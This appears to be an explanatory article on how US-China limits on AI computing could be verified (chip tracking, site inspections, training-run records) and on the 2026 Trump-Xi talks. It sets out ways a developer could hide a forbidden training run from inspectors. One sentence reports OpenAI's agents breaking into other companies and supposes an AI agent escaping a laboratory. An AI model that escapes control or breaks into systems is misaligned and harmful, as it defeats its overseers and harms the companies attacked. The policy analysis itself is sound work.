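This method is closer to everyday use than the others. In December 2025 Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software for tracking its chips, which can estimate their location from such delays. But a smuggler could leave the software out or keep the chips off the internet. Someone who extracted a chip's key could also respond in its place from another country.

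Location checks would reveal where a country keeps its computing power, and a rival could use that information to choose targets in a war. They also require trust in whoever made the chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoors" in the H20 chip, after American politicians proposed compulsory tracking. Nvidia denied that there were any. China would be unlikely to rely on a check run by an American company, and the United States would be unlikely to rely on one run by Huawei.

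Governments can find the largest data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI, for example, estimates their capacity from satellite images and public permits, using clues such as cooling equipment. Inspectors on site could then count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and read the electricity meters.

A developer could make a large training run harder to detect by splitting it among smaller sites. The 32,000 H100s that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in three months could be divided among 20 sites of 1,600. The chips at each site would draw about 1.1 megawatts, which would not stand out among ordinary data centres. Training across 20 sites would be slower, but it is unclear by how much.

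Timing is a bigger problem at the large sites. A company with 300,000 H100s in one place could complete the same run in about ten days, so inspectors who came twice a year might arrive long after it finished. They would need to leave instruments on site, and the host would worry about what else those instruments recorded. Even a short visit could expose the layout of the network, the names of customers and weaknesses in security. Neither government would readily admit the other's inspectors to a data centre that its armed forces or intelligence agencies use.

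**Records of training runs.** The last step is to check what the chips did. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that the developer regularly save a copy of the unfinished model during training and give the inspector a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After the run, the inspector picks a few intervals at random. The developer supplies the saved copies and training data for those intervals, and the inspector repeats that part of the training to see whether the results match. Checking three days of a 90-day run would take about 3 per cent of the original computing.

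Researchers have tested such methods on small language models, and others have forged the records that some earlier versions relied on. Repeating a calculation on different chips produces small differences, so an inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept. The fingerprints reveal nothing by themselves, but the saved copies contain the model and show how it learned, which are a company's most valuable secrets. The inspector would therefore have to work in a sealed facility that both sides trusted, with no way to take the files out.

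The records can show that a declared run was what the developer said it was, but not that there was no other run. For that, inspectors would have to account for all the chips' working time. This is difficult because nobody outside the company knows exactly how efficiently the chips ran. At full speed, 130,000 H100s would perform about 10^27 operations in 90 days. If they really ran at 40 per cent of that but the company reported 30 per cent, the difference would be:

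0.1 × 10^27 = 10^26 FLOP

The company could therefore hide an entire reportable run by plausibly claiming that its chips had been less busy than they were. Electricity readings would help, since a chip usually uses more power when it works harder, but they might not reveal a difference of ten percentage points.

How much verification an agreement needs depends on the rule. A neutral export rule could rely mainly on registers and location checks, which reveal the least. A limit on training also needs inspections and records, and the largest companies could hide a forbidden run most easily. A limit would be easier to enforce if it were far above the computing power a company could conceal, as long as training dangerous models took more than the limit. None of these methods would help much with a finished model that someone has already published or stolen.

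### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The two governments have so far discussed much less than this. Trump and Xi talked about AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), which was published before they met again in September.

At the second meeting, in Washington, the United States and China set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly the same. Both describe the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", but the White House wrote "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The two countries also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new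 AI safety* (2026).

Neither text limits what anyone may build or sell. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions the summit left unresolved. An incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July, a quick explanation might stop Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. Such a channel needs no inspectors, which is probably one reason the governments could agree on it.

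Accounts of Trump and Xi's third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ. The two presidents agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. In its readout, China promised more cooperation on AI, as China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reports. Bessent gave the most specific account the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

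Bessent's description is ambiguous. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but the second might allow it if a person had ordered the operation. Unless the two governments agree on a precise text, neither could easily accuse the other of breaking the promise.

Chip controls caused tension at the summit, but there is no good evidence that the presidents negotiated over them. The US government had issued its rule on overseas data centres three days earlier, as Trump set off for Asia (The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026). *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (Diniar, 2026), an Indonesian report based on Reuters, describes the talks as covering access to chips, but the remarks it quotes on chip sales appear to come from Trump's television interview, not the meeting.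 Trump confirms only that he and Xi talked about AI over dinner (AsiaOne's *Trump says he referred to ex-Nvidia boss Huang's situation 'briefly'*, 2026).

American statements afterwards did not suggest a concession. Bessent said the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that remote access "has been curtailed". He called the trade talks "robust" but gave no details. On 20 November Trump said he wanted only older chips to go to China and would not mind if none did, while also describing a "very comprehensive deal" under negotiation (The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China*, 2026). He may intend to include chips in that deal, but he has not said what China would have to do to get better ones.

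Bessent treated AI safety and chip controls as separate matters. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. In the 1970s, Western governments similarly agreed with Moscow on nuclear exports while keeping CoCom. Separating the two issues is a workable basis for talks about accidents but a poor one for a common limit on compute, because China would accept restrictions on its laboratories while the American restrictions on its chip supply stayed in place.

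China also has reasons to bring chips into the negotiations. Its commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the November rule, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told China Money Network that Beijing needs to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
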